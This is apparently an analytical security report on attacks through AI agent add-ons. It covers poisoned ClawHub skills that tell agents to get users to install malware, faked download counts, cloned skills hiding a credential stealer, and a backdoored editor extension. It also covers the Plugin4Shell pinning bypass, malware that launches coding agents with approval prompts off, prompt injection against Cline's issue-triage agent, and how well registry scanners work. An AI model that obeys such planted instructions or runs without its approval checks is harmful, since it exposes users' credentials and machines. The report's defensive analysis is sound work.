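The skill yahoofinance, published on ClawHub by the account JordanPrater, was advertised as a way to retrieve stock data but had no financial functions. Its SKILL.md file listed a required program named openclawcli, which sounded like part of OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) uses the skill to show how a stranger's text can gain the same authority as instructions from the operator, the person who runs the agent.

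When OpenClaw loads a skill, it adds the text to the model's context without separating it from the operator's own instructions. The agent then tells the user to install openclawcli. The user trusts the agent and runs the install command, which starts the attacker's program. The attacker has not broken any access control, because the skill was in a place that OpenClaw reserves for instructions the operator wants followed.

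OpenClaw's command rules and sandbox restrict the agent, but they do not cover the last step of the attack, in which the user types a command into a terminal. Suwansathit and colleagues somewhat overstate the attack's novelty when they say in their abstract that it ran "entirely within the LLM context", since by their own account the user ran the malware.

The harness supplies only a short description of each skill at the start of a session, not the whole SKILL.md file, as they also say. The model may not open the file until it needs it, which would delay the request for openclawcli until the user asked about a share price. The delay would not make the request much less convincing, since the harness has already presented the skill as a guide for the task.

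As with README files, users want the agent to follow a skill's instructions. A model that ignored all skill instructions would be safer, but it would make skills useless.

Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw did not check a skill's digital signature or compare the file with a known fingerprint. These checks can reveal that someone altered a skill after its author published it, but they would not have exposed yahoofinance, whose author was the attacker. Telling the user that the request to install a program came from an unknown publisher would probably have helped more.

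### Counting malicious skills

Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious in early 2026 range from about 2% to 17%. *ClawdPwned* reports the lowest share, having assessed skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in software built on language models. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reports the highest, and KBI.Media's piece of the same title (2026) dates it to February 9.

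| Source | Date in 2026 | Sample | Result | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ClawdPwned* | Not given | 2,556 public skills | 49 (1.9%) | Skills judged "likely malicious" |
| Koi | About February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious skills, each confirmed by a researcher |
| Koi | February 16 | More than 10,700 skills | 824 (at most 7.7%) | Malicious skills found since the first audit began |
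| McCarty for OpenSourceMalware | February 1–3 | Not given | 386 | Malicious skills from seven accounts |
| VirusTotal | February 2 | More than 3,016 skills | 314 | Malicious skills from one account |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | About 17% | Skills with malicious behaviour |

These counts overlap heavily, so they can't be added together. hightower6eu uploaded all 314 of the skills VirusTotal counted and 354 of McCarty's 386, and copies of the same auto-updater also appear in Koi's list. Koi's figure of 11.9% therefore mostly reflects a few lures uploaded many times. It does not measure the share of skill authors who were criminals or a user's chance of choosing a malicious skill.

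Koi's second count was more than double its first, but the registry had grown even faster, so the malicious share fell. The true share on February 16 may have been even lower, because the 824 skills Koi counted may include some that ClawHub had already removed.

McCarty's total has inconsistencies, but they affect only a small part of it. His text gives 386 as the size of the second wave, but the 386 in his table includes accounts from the first wave. The table also seems to count a Tesla skill that he marks elsewhere as not malicious.

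Timing may explain the low number in *ClawdPwned*. The paper covers 301 fewer skills than Koi's first audit, and several of its examples come from accounts active in the first wave. If the researchers copied the registry before hightower6eu's mass upload, they would have missed most of the campaign. They may also have used different criteria.

*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, counts at least 1,184 malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub. It also reports that 3,498 skills remained after a large removal. The 1,184 include skills that were no longer on ClawHub, so the two figures do not show that a third of the registry was malicious.

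Most of these companies had something to promote. Koi and Bitdefender advertised their own free skill checkers alongside the results, and VirusTotal proposed that ClawHub use its scanner. Koi's first count is still the easiest to check, because Koi audited the whole registry and published the names of all 341 skills. Bitdefender's percentage is much harder to assess without a sample size.

### Malicious or merely vulnerable

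A malicious skill is written to cause harm, while a vulnerable one contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, such as a password left in the file or a command that accepts unchecked text. VirusTotal makes this distinction and found many skills of both kinds. A vulnerable skill can be fixed by its author, but the registry has to remove a malicious one.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in about 26% of the skills it examined. This figure comes from automated checks and covers weaknesses as well as attacks, so it does not show that a quarter of skills are malware. People sometimes quote it alongside the ClawHub counts, although it comes from other catalogues.

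Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding flaws in code, blurred the distinction in a February 5 headline that announced prompt injection in 36% of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads". Since 1,467 is roughly 36% of 4,000, the two numbers may describe the same group of skills. That would be several times as many as Koi had confirmed a few days earlier, so Snyk's category is probably much broader than working malware. Snyk also reported a critical security flaw in 13% of skills, which is a different measure.

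It can be hard to tell whether a skill's author meant harm. *ClawdPwned* counts a shopping skill as malicious because it collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own. A shopping skill needs some way to pay, so this is weaker evidence of malicious intent than a link to an infostealer.

Some skills are harmful without containing or downloading malware. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a financial advice skill with instructions for the agent to use links that paid the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products after installation by editing a list on a website. An antivirus program would not flag the skill, and the advice would look ordinary to the user.

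### O'Reilly's false downloads

In late January, before the mass upload, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the company Dvuln, showed how easily a harmful skill could become popular. He published "What Would Elon Do", a skill that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. Anyone who used it saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

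ClawHub showed each skill's download count but did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. O'Reilly used a script to raise his skill's count to more than 4,000. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it, he told The Stack (*A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*). He had no comparison skill whose count had not been inflated, so the experiment can't show how many of them downloaded his because of the count. Some may have downloaded it for its title regardless of the count.

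O'Reilly put the instruction to contact his server in a secondary file, which the agent read when someone activated the skill. A user who opened only SKILL.md would not have seen it. *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* describes the instruction as a prompt injection written for Claude Code.

He concludes that people can no longer protect themselves by reading software before they run it, because a skill's effect depends on how the model interprets it. Reading does have this limit for subtle instructions, but his conclusion is too pessimistic about the campaign that followed, in which many of the harmful instructions were at the top of the file. Reading the whole folder is still worthwhile, even though it cannot prove that a skill is safe.

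Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports another flaw that let attackers inflate ClawHub's download counts. Silverfort, which sells identity security, tested the flaw with an Outlook skill that secretly transferred a small amount of data. The skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. The number of people affected was probably smaller, since one person could run the skill more than once.

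False download counts can mislead agents as well as users. Downloads affected the order of ClawHub's search results, which agents also used to find skills, so a false count could influence an installation even if the user never looked at it.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In July 2026 an attacker used clean copies of real skills to build an audience before adding malware. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found the campaign while looking for examples for a conference talk.

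On July 2 the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a very similar name. The skills from this copy appeared on skills.sh by July 5 and were still harmless. On July 11 the attacker added a malicious command to the skills' setup guide. An agent that followed the guide would download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent out what it found.

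The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several skills also referred to one another, so a harmless-looking skill could lead the agent to the command through two or three other files. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned agents not to use the genuine installer.

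The same attacker uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Others spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills remained on skills.sh for about three weeks after they became malicious, and at times appeared on its list of trending skills. The difference suggests that researchers were watching PyPI much more closely than skills.sh, though two packages are a small sample.

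Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and the code within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these installs downloads in its headline, though the article explains that the figure does not count unique users.

The 1.7 million is the sum of the install counters for every skill in the family. Zenity shows several of these counters near 300,000. If most users installed the whole set together, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations, each counted about six times. Some of those could be repeat installations by the same person or by automated systems. One skill's counter had already reached 2,264 on July 5, three days after the attacker's first visible activity on GitHub, which is surprisingly fast for an unknown copy. The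 attacker may have inflated the number, although Zenity reports no evidence of this.

An installation could lead to theft only if the agent then reached the setup guide and followed it, or if the user ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. In its own tests, Zenity observed the malware collecting credentials, but it says it does not know how many people were affected.

Probably only a small part of the installs came during the clean period. On July 11 the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six skills. Even if those all came in a single day, six days at that rate would add up to about 280,000. The rest came after the skills had turned malicious, when a careful reader could have found the command in the setup guide.

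Pinning, which fixes an add-on to one reviewed version, would have protected someone who had installed the clean skills before July 11. Later users would have pinned the malicious version unless they had also checked the setup guide. Removing the skills from the registry did not delete copies already on users' machines. Zenity advises anyone who ran the malware to treat the whole machine as compromised, and anyone who might have run it to replace the credentials on the machine.

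## Tampered extensions, plugins and packages

A close look at the account name might have warned people who installed the cloned Paperclip skills that the copy was a stranger's. That check fails when an attacker reaches users through the genuine product. A program's makers keep its code in a repository, release it with a publishing credential, and distribute it through a registry and its servers. Most programs also include code from other projects. An attacker who controls any one of these can deliver harmful code under the program's real name.

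### From a leaked key to a backdoored extension

Developers who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension through Cursor on October 29, 2026, may have received a version with a backdoor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to Fireworks AI, a supplier Cursor used to train and run models. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from that storage area.

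The data included records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor was allowed to train models on them because the customers had not turned on its Privacy Mode. Like OpenClaw's session transcripts, such records can include passwords, and a few still contained credentials. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but the credentials in the records let the attacker into some of the online tools that Cursor uses.

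Cursor does not say whose credentials the attacker used to access these tools. A customer's credentials would not normally work there, so at least one credential probably belonged to someone at Cursor. If that credential came from a 2025 session, it had not been changed for about ten months or more. A credential that expired after a few hours would have been useless to the attacker by then.

The tools held archived source code, emails with customers, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team. The attacker used one stolen credential to get into the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor takes extensions from Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, and serves users copies from this cache. The attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension in the cache but did not change Open VSX.

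Cursor's account covers the discovery of the intrusion before the false extension. If the events happened in that order, Cursor was already revoking credentials when the attacker used one it had not yet replaced.

Fireworks disclosed two breaches in October. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), it discovered on October 6 that criminals had stolen customers' secrets. In the other breach, an intruder reached its development machines on October 24. Cursor does not say which breach exposed its key. If it was the first, Fireworks discovered the theft about three weeks before the false extension appeared, which should have been enough time to replace the key.

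### What the extension did

Hall (2026) published an early analysis of the backdoor, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. Hall runs Phorion, which sells Mac security software. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user did anything with it. The rest of the file looked like the ordinary extension.

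The code tried to give the attacker a way to log in later. Cursor's *Security notice* says that it added the attacker's key to the SSH keys accepted for the user's account, tried to switch on the computer's SSH service, and tried to open a connection to the attacker's server. Background scripts retried the connection about once a minute. The attacker could have used it to get back in even if a router or firewall blocked incoming connections.

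The extension also sent the attacker the user's name, email address and public internet address, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. Hall told Help Net Security that the attacker could tell from the names alone which machines held cloud credentials and were worth attacking first.

Switching on SSH takes administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and Mac machines. On Macs, a faulty check in the code often skipped this step. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to machines where the step failed, but this is true only if SSH was not already on. Hall points out that the backdoor was ready to use on any Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Developers are probably more likely than most people to have done so, since they often work on one machine from another.

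Cursor got the attacker's hosting company to take the server offline, which broke the connection. Uninstalling the extension does not remove the key or the background scripts. Cursor published scripts that find and delete them, and advises owners of affected machines to consider rebuilding them completely. They should also use a different computer to replace every credential the affected machine could reach.

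The false extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor said at most 5,000 users could have received the code. That figure includes everyone who requested certain cached versions that day, so the number of infected machines may be much lower.

In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. It added version 2.1.312 on October 30, according to the Japanese edition of the notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. Anyone who had installed 2.1.312 and read only the first notice would have thought they were safe. The revised notice also lists different file fingerprints for the Mac versions, so a company that had searched its machines for the original fingerprint needed to search again.

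### Which copies were clean

Early reports differed on how far the malicious version had spread. Hall wrote that Cursor had also pulled version 2.1.313 from npm and the VS Code registry, which suggested that those copies might be unsafe too. Help Net Security reported that Phorion had found the package on Open VSX, then added an update in which Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was affected. Cursor later confirmed that Open VSX was not affected.

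*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that the malicious packages were not distributed through its VS Code marketplace or Anthropic's npm package, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised. Anthropic's confirmation is second-hand, since the company had not immediately answered Reuters' request for comment (*Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, 2026). However, Microsoft can check its own marketplace directly, and it also owns GitHub, which runs npm.

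The attacker had Cursor's credentials and apparently none of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had signed the extension and the editor had checked that signature before installing it, the altered file would have failed the check. Sharma recommends monitoring what an extension does, because a coding extension has no reason to add SSH keys. Monitoring could catch such an attack, but only once the code is running.

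### How Plugin4Shell defeated pinning

Pinning is meant to keep a reviewed add-on from changing. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, gives each saved version a 40-character fingerprint calculated from its contents, so changing even one letter changes the fingerprint. A marketplace can list the fingerprint of the plugin version it reviewed, and the agent should then install that version even if the plugin's owner has since changed the code.

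In September 2026 the security company AIR described a flaw, Plugin4Shell, that broke this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the reviewed version from Git but did not check that they had received it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

In three of the agents, the flaw came from how Git handles names. Git normally lets a repository's owner give a branch, a separate line of development, a name that looks exactly like a fingerprint. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that Git could then supply the branch's contents instead of the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently but had the same weakness. To prevent this substitution, an agent only has to compare the fingerprint of what it received with the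 one it requested.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approves a new version and changes the listed fingerprint, every agent with the plugin fetches it again. The owner could submit a harmless update for review and deliver different code to people who had installed the plugin months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, also stresses that the victim does not have to click anything.

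The attacker still needs control of a plugin that people already use, and AIR describes two ways to get it. An attacker can publish a useful plugin and wait. AIR says its own plugin reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. An attacker can also take over another developer's repository. In separate research, AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, with a combined reach of 134,000 agents.

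AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but its conclusion that the whole chain is "proven end to end" also relies on evidence for the takeovers from separate projects. That evidence doesn't show that criminals have used the takeovers together with Plugin4Shell. AIR's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is also hard to accept, because attackers had been reaching agent users through ClawHub since January.

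GitHub rejects branch names that look like fingerprints, so plugins hosted there were protected from the version of the flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow such names.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June, about three months before the public reports.

| Agent | Maker's response | What it means for users |
| --- | --- | --- |
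| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Updating removes the flaw |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Updating removes the flaw |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by September 18 | Plugins hosted outside GitHub remain a risk |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the program and plans no fix | Users have to switch to another agent to be safe |

GitHub defended Copilot by pointing out that its site blocks the branch names. AIR correctly replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, so GitHub's answer is incomplete. Google has ended support for Gemini CLI and directs its users to Antigravity. That is a normal decision for a free program, but Google knew about the flaw, and people who miss the announcement will probably keep using the old version. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same version numbers for the Claude Code and Codex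 fixes on October 6.

### What a pin can and cannot fix

Many plugins may have no pin. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns that updates to Claude Code plugins come with no fixed version and no fingerprint, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment. AIR, by contrast, describes Claude Code as supporting pins. The two accounts probably concern different cases, since an agent can enforce a pin only if the marketplace lists one.

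An attacker who gets into a repository doesn't need Plugin4Shell if there is no pin. Such break-ins are common. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that someone with stolen GitHub credentials began adding password-stealing code to tens of thousands of repositories on November 10, 2026, and that the code ran in more than 1,800 of them. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* reports that AIR counted 20 repositories taken over from genuine developers in another campaign that month.

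Red Hat also points out that a single installation can bring in a chain of parts. A skill may call a command that starts a script, and the script may contact an MCP server. The user agreed to the installation but not to each part. A fingerprint covers the files in the plugin's repository, but not a program that one of those files downloads later.

In the Cursor attack, the attacker altered the files for two version numbers, so a developer who had pinned the extension to version 2.1.312 and installed it on a new machine that day could still have received the backdoor. Pinning the extension to a fingerprint of its files would have revealed the swap, because the fingerprint changes when the contents do.

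Pins also hold back security fixes along with unwanted changes. Users of Claude Code had to update to get rid of Plugin4Shell, but users of the Claude Code extension in Cursor could get the backdoor by updating. Waiting a day or two before installing routine updates would have avoided the Cursor attack, which lasted 11 hours. However, users should install fixes for flaws that attackers already know about at once.

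### Nx, Cline and LiteLLM

Attackers can also publish a malicious release through the official channel if they steal the maintainer's publishing credential. On August 26, 2025, attackers did this to Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, after exploiting a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub. The malicious versions stayed on npm for a few hours. Some developers received one just by opening their editor, because Nx's editor extension fetched the newest release to check its version number.

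The malware collected access tokens and other secrets with ordinary code, and also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q on the victim's machine. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it in plain English to find files that might hold wallets or keys. The malware then posted the results in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could read them.

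An agent is useful to such malware because it can search for a kind of file without a list of exact filenames, and because security software treats it as normal for an agent to read many files. The malware already ran with the user's permissions, so it did not need the agent to gain access. Developers who had kept their approval prompts on were no better protected, because the malware started the agent with them turned off.

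On February 17, 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent, on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, another agent, without being asked. The direct harm was small because it was the genuine OpenClaw and the installation did not start the gateway, but the attacker could just as easily have added an infostealer.

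Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a likely route for the attack. Cline's developers used an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone could file. Khan showed that text in a report's title could lead the agent to run commands in the project's build system, which could give an attacker the credentials for publishing releases. Prompt injection against one agent could therefore harm people who had never read the planted text and whose own agents had worked correctly.

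In March 2026 attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many language models. The attackers used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credential, then put two malicious versions of the library on PyPI. One developer noticed the malware because it overloaded his computer. He had not installed LiteLLM himself; an MCP server in his copy of Cursor depended on it and had downloaded it automatically.

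That developer could have read every line of the MCP server's code and found nothing harmful. He would have had to check the exact version of each library it used to find the danger. Software tools can do this by keeping a list of fingerprints of approved library versions, but many MCP servers download the latest version of whatever they need when they start.

### Packages that the agent chooses

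When a developer asks an agent to add a function or connect to a service, the agent, rather than the developer, may choose the package. It can base its choice on a web search or on the model's training data, which may be years old. A package that was popular in that data may no longer be maintained.

In November 2026 Glow Labs found that agents asked to set up a tool sometimes chose abandoned MCP servers. An abandoned server is not malicious, but nobody fixes its flaws or responds to reports. It may also be easier to hijack, because the owner is less likely to notice a stolen account. A developer who asked only for a working connection could easily take a successful setup as a sign that the agent had chosen well.

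This problem can arise even when the request is reasonable and no text is planted or mistaken, so defences against prompt injection would not help. In the case of the unregistered names in company documentation, by contrast, the agents followed faulty instructions.

An add-on can also deliberately influence which package an agent chooses. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a marketplace plugin can give Claude Code skills for managing a project's packages. These skills can steer the agent toward a package the attacker has chosen. SentinelOne sells security software, but the mechanism follows from how skills work.

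The chosen package then becomes part of the developer's project. Colleagues who build the project will install the package on their own machines, even if they don't use an agent, and it will remain in the project after the developer removes the plugin.

Developers can decide for themselves which packages to install by asking the agent to name each package and its source before installing anything. They can then check whether the service's own website links to the package and when the maintainers last released a version. This takes a few minutes per package, which is reasonable for one new MCP server but hard to keep up when an agent adds dozens of libraries in an afternoon. A company could instead let its agents install only packages that its staff have already checked.

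## How well registries screen skills

Few developers have colleagues who can check every skill before an agent uses it, so most rely on whatever checks the registry runs. ClawHub apparently had none when attackers uploaded many infostealers to it in early 2026, but by November it ran several scanners on each skill. Some registries still have no scanners. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists none for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files. The registry skills.sh, where the cloned Paperclip skills appeared, uses scanners from three security companies, but outsiders cannot inspect how they work.

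### What ClawHub checks

Under the partnership with VirusTotal that began in February, ClawHub packed each published skill into an archive and computed the archive's fingerprint. If VirusTotal had already analysed an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub used the existing result. Otherwise it uploaded the archive, and a Google language model read SKILL.md and the files it referred to, then summarised what the skill would do. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills every day, which could catch malware that VirusTotal had only just started detecting.

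OpenClaw's developers soon gave VirusTotal a smaller role. According to a May copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, ClawHub no longer hides skills based on the opinion of VirusTotal's language model, and new uploads wait for a separate language-model review. If ClawHub's own fixed rules identify a skill as malicious, ClawHub hides everything its publisher has uploaded until someone lifts the hold. In June OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. It also described how ClawScan, ClawHub's review system, weighs the scanners' results and the publisher's record before giving a verdict.

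| Date in 2026 | What mainly decided the outcome | Role of VirusTotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | VirusTotal's language model | Its result approved, marked or blocked a skill |
| May | ClawHub's fixed rules and language-model review | Supporting evidence |
| June | ClawScan | One of three scanners |
| September | ClawScan, with Tencent's scanner A.I.G added | Supporting evidence |
| November | ClawScan, using SkillSpector and A.I.G | No longer listed |

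The September and November rows come from two versions of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. In the November version, "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means users should read the findings before installing, "Warn" means they should be extra cautious, and "Malicious" means they should not install the skill. A separate risk level describes how much the skill could do if it worked as intended. A skill for publishing articles might get "Review" and medium risk only because it can post from the user's account.

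The November documentation doesn't say how often ClawHub rescans skills, so users can't assume that the daily rescans have continued. Daily rescans could be expensive. Yang and colleagues estimated that A.I.G costs about half a cent to 55 cents per skill, depending on the language model. At those prices, scanning all 68,096 skills that ClawHub listed in July would cost roughly $320 to $37,700.

### Three ways to examine a skill

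Static analysis compares a skill's files with fixed rules, without running them. A rule might match a password in the text or a command that downloads and starts a program. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it detects only what the rules cover, and an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. It works best on known malware inside the skill. A language model can also read the instructions and compare them with the skill's stated purpose, so it might notice that a weather skill has no reason to read SSH keys. However, it may judge the same skill differently on another run.

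The three scanners look for different things, so they rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared their results for 67,453 skills on May 31. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of these, but all three flagged only 468. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the registry. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so the organizations behind the registry and one of the scanners had an interest in the results.

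VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. ClawScan had VirusTotal's results when it made its judgments, so these figures don't show that VirusTotal catches 73% of malicious skills. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a language model produced ClawScan's verdicts and that they are not a reliable record of which skills were malicious.

Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 skills known to be malicious and 591 known to be harmless. Most were artificial, but some came from public registries. The ranges in the table show how results varied among three language models. No registry in the study used skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent to review a skill.

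| Scanner | Malicious skills it blocked | Harmless skills it blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, static rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| A.I.G | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

ClawHub also uses other scanners, so the 7.4% is not the share of malicious skills it catches overall. The higher percentages are probably too optimistic for everyday use, because the researchers left out skills that were risky but not malicious and skills whose purpose was unclear, which a registry also has to judge.

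Static rules usually missed malicious skills because they did not detect the harmful part. Scanners with a language model often detected it but rated it as minor or dismissed it. They also blocked harmless skills for normal behaviour. For example, they blocked a skill that makes phone calls for its user because it sent an access key to the service that had issued it, which it had to do to log in.

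In three runs of each scanner on the same set of real registry skills, A.I.G's verdict changed for 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. The set was unusually hard because all its harmless skills had earlier been labelled malicious, and the test used only one, fairly small model. Still, a user who sees a single result on a web page cannot tell how stable it is.

Skill-vetter made fewer mistakes after the researchers improved its instructions, partly by telling it to consider whether a sensitive action served the skill's purpose. They tested it on 150 new malicious skills and 150 harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, the average number of harmless skills it blocked fell from 66 to 9, and the number of malicious ones it missed fell from 11 to 6.

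### Checking the scanners against people

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. As of June 22, all three scanners (a language model, static analysis and VirusTotal) had given usable results for 61,990 listings. They disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%. Xiong and Zhang counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" results as flags, and nearly all flags were "suspicious". All three scanners flagged only 446 listings, while the language model alone flagged 15,874.

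To find out which scanner was right, the researchers needed the exact files that the scanners had examined. They took an archive of ClawHub from March 20 and kept only the skills whose latest version in June had identical files. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the remaining 276 skills. The researchers selected 180 of the 276, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, including every combination of scanner results.

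Two annotators with seven and five years' experience labelled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69. Their flags meant that a skill raised a definite concern worth reviewing, for example about privacy or money, not that it was malicious. They did not flag a skill just because it could run commands or use a password, if it came with a stated reason for needing this and adequate safeguards.

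Xiong and Zhang report three measures for each scanner:

- Sensitivity is the share of skills of concern that the scanner flags.
- Specificity is the share of the other skills that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of its flags that the human reviewers agreed with.

They weighted the results to represent all 276 skills in the pool. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
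| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The language model found the most skills of concern, but it also flagged almost one in five of the other skills. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the skills of concern. VirusTotal missed three-quarters of them, partly because the annotators were looking for more than malware. They also counted skills that handle private data carelessly, which antivirus engines are not designed to detect, so the audit does not show that VirusTotal misses the same share of malicious skills.

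Showing a warning whenever any of the three scanners flags a skill would have helped little. The annotators found concerns in an estimated 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged. Xiong and Zhang's figures imply that the three scanners together caught about 65% of the skills of concern in the pool, compared with 61% for the language model alone. The three scanners also flagged about 31% of the other skills, compared with 19% for the language model. The two other scanners may be more useful against malware, which the audit did not measure separately.

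### What the rates mean for a large registry

The language model's precision depends on how common skills of concern are. They made up about 39% of Xiong and Zhang's pool. If they made up 5% of a registry of 10,000 skills, the model would find about 305 of the 500, given its sensitivity of 61.06%. With a specificity of 81.28%, it would also flag about 1,778 of the other 9,500, so only about 15% of the flagged skills would be of concern.

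| Scanner | Skills of concern found | Skills of concern missed | Other skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 305 | 195 | 1,778 | 15% |
| Static analysis | 108 | 392 | 439 | 20% |
| VirusTotal | 126 | 374 | 1,469 | 8% |

The language model works exactly as well as before, but its precision drops from 67% to 15% because there are many more harmless skills for it to flag by mistake. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need almost 350 hours to check all 2,083. Checking the flags from static analysis would take only about 90 hours, but static analysis would miss 392 of the 500 skills of concern.

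The 5% is an assumption. If it held for ClawHub, the language model would flag about 21% of all skills there, but in June it flagged more than a third. Either the share of skills with concerns is higher on ClawHub, possibly much higher, or the scanner raises more false alarms there than it did in the pool.

The rates may not generalize. They come from 180 labelled skills in a pool of 276 that had all gone at least three months without a new version. Newer or frequently updated skills could give different results, as could the scanners ClawHub has added since. Even if the pool were typical, the intervals would allow for 1,263 to 2,273 false alarms from the language model.

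### Powerful skills and few reviewers

Users could find problems that scanners miss, but few leave any public sign of having looked. In June, only 1.72% of ClawHub's listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. People can also star a listing without reading its files.

Xiong and Zhang wrote twelve rules to search the text of the same skills for signs that they use privileges such as reading files, running commands or handling credentials. Of the 64,324 skills with readable text, 85.06% matched at least one rule. About 58% showed signs of running commands, 57% of using the network, and 1.61% of destructive actions such as deleting files.

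These rules are so broad that a web address in the text can count as evidence of network use. Xiong and Zhang have not yet checked them against human judgment. A match also doesn't show that the user's agent would allow the action. The 85.06% is therefore closer to the share of skills whose permissions deserve review than to the share that are dangerous.

Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from permissions that skill authors had listed in the designated part of the file. The rest came from searching the text, so a user who wanted to know what a skill could do would usually have had to read its text.

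Outside researchers have also lost access to some of the material they need. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and the text of user comments disappeared from the listing pages. Xiong and Zhang could do their audit only because they had already copied the archive.

### Updates and outside downloads

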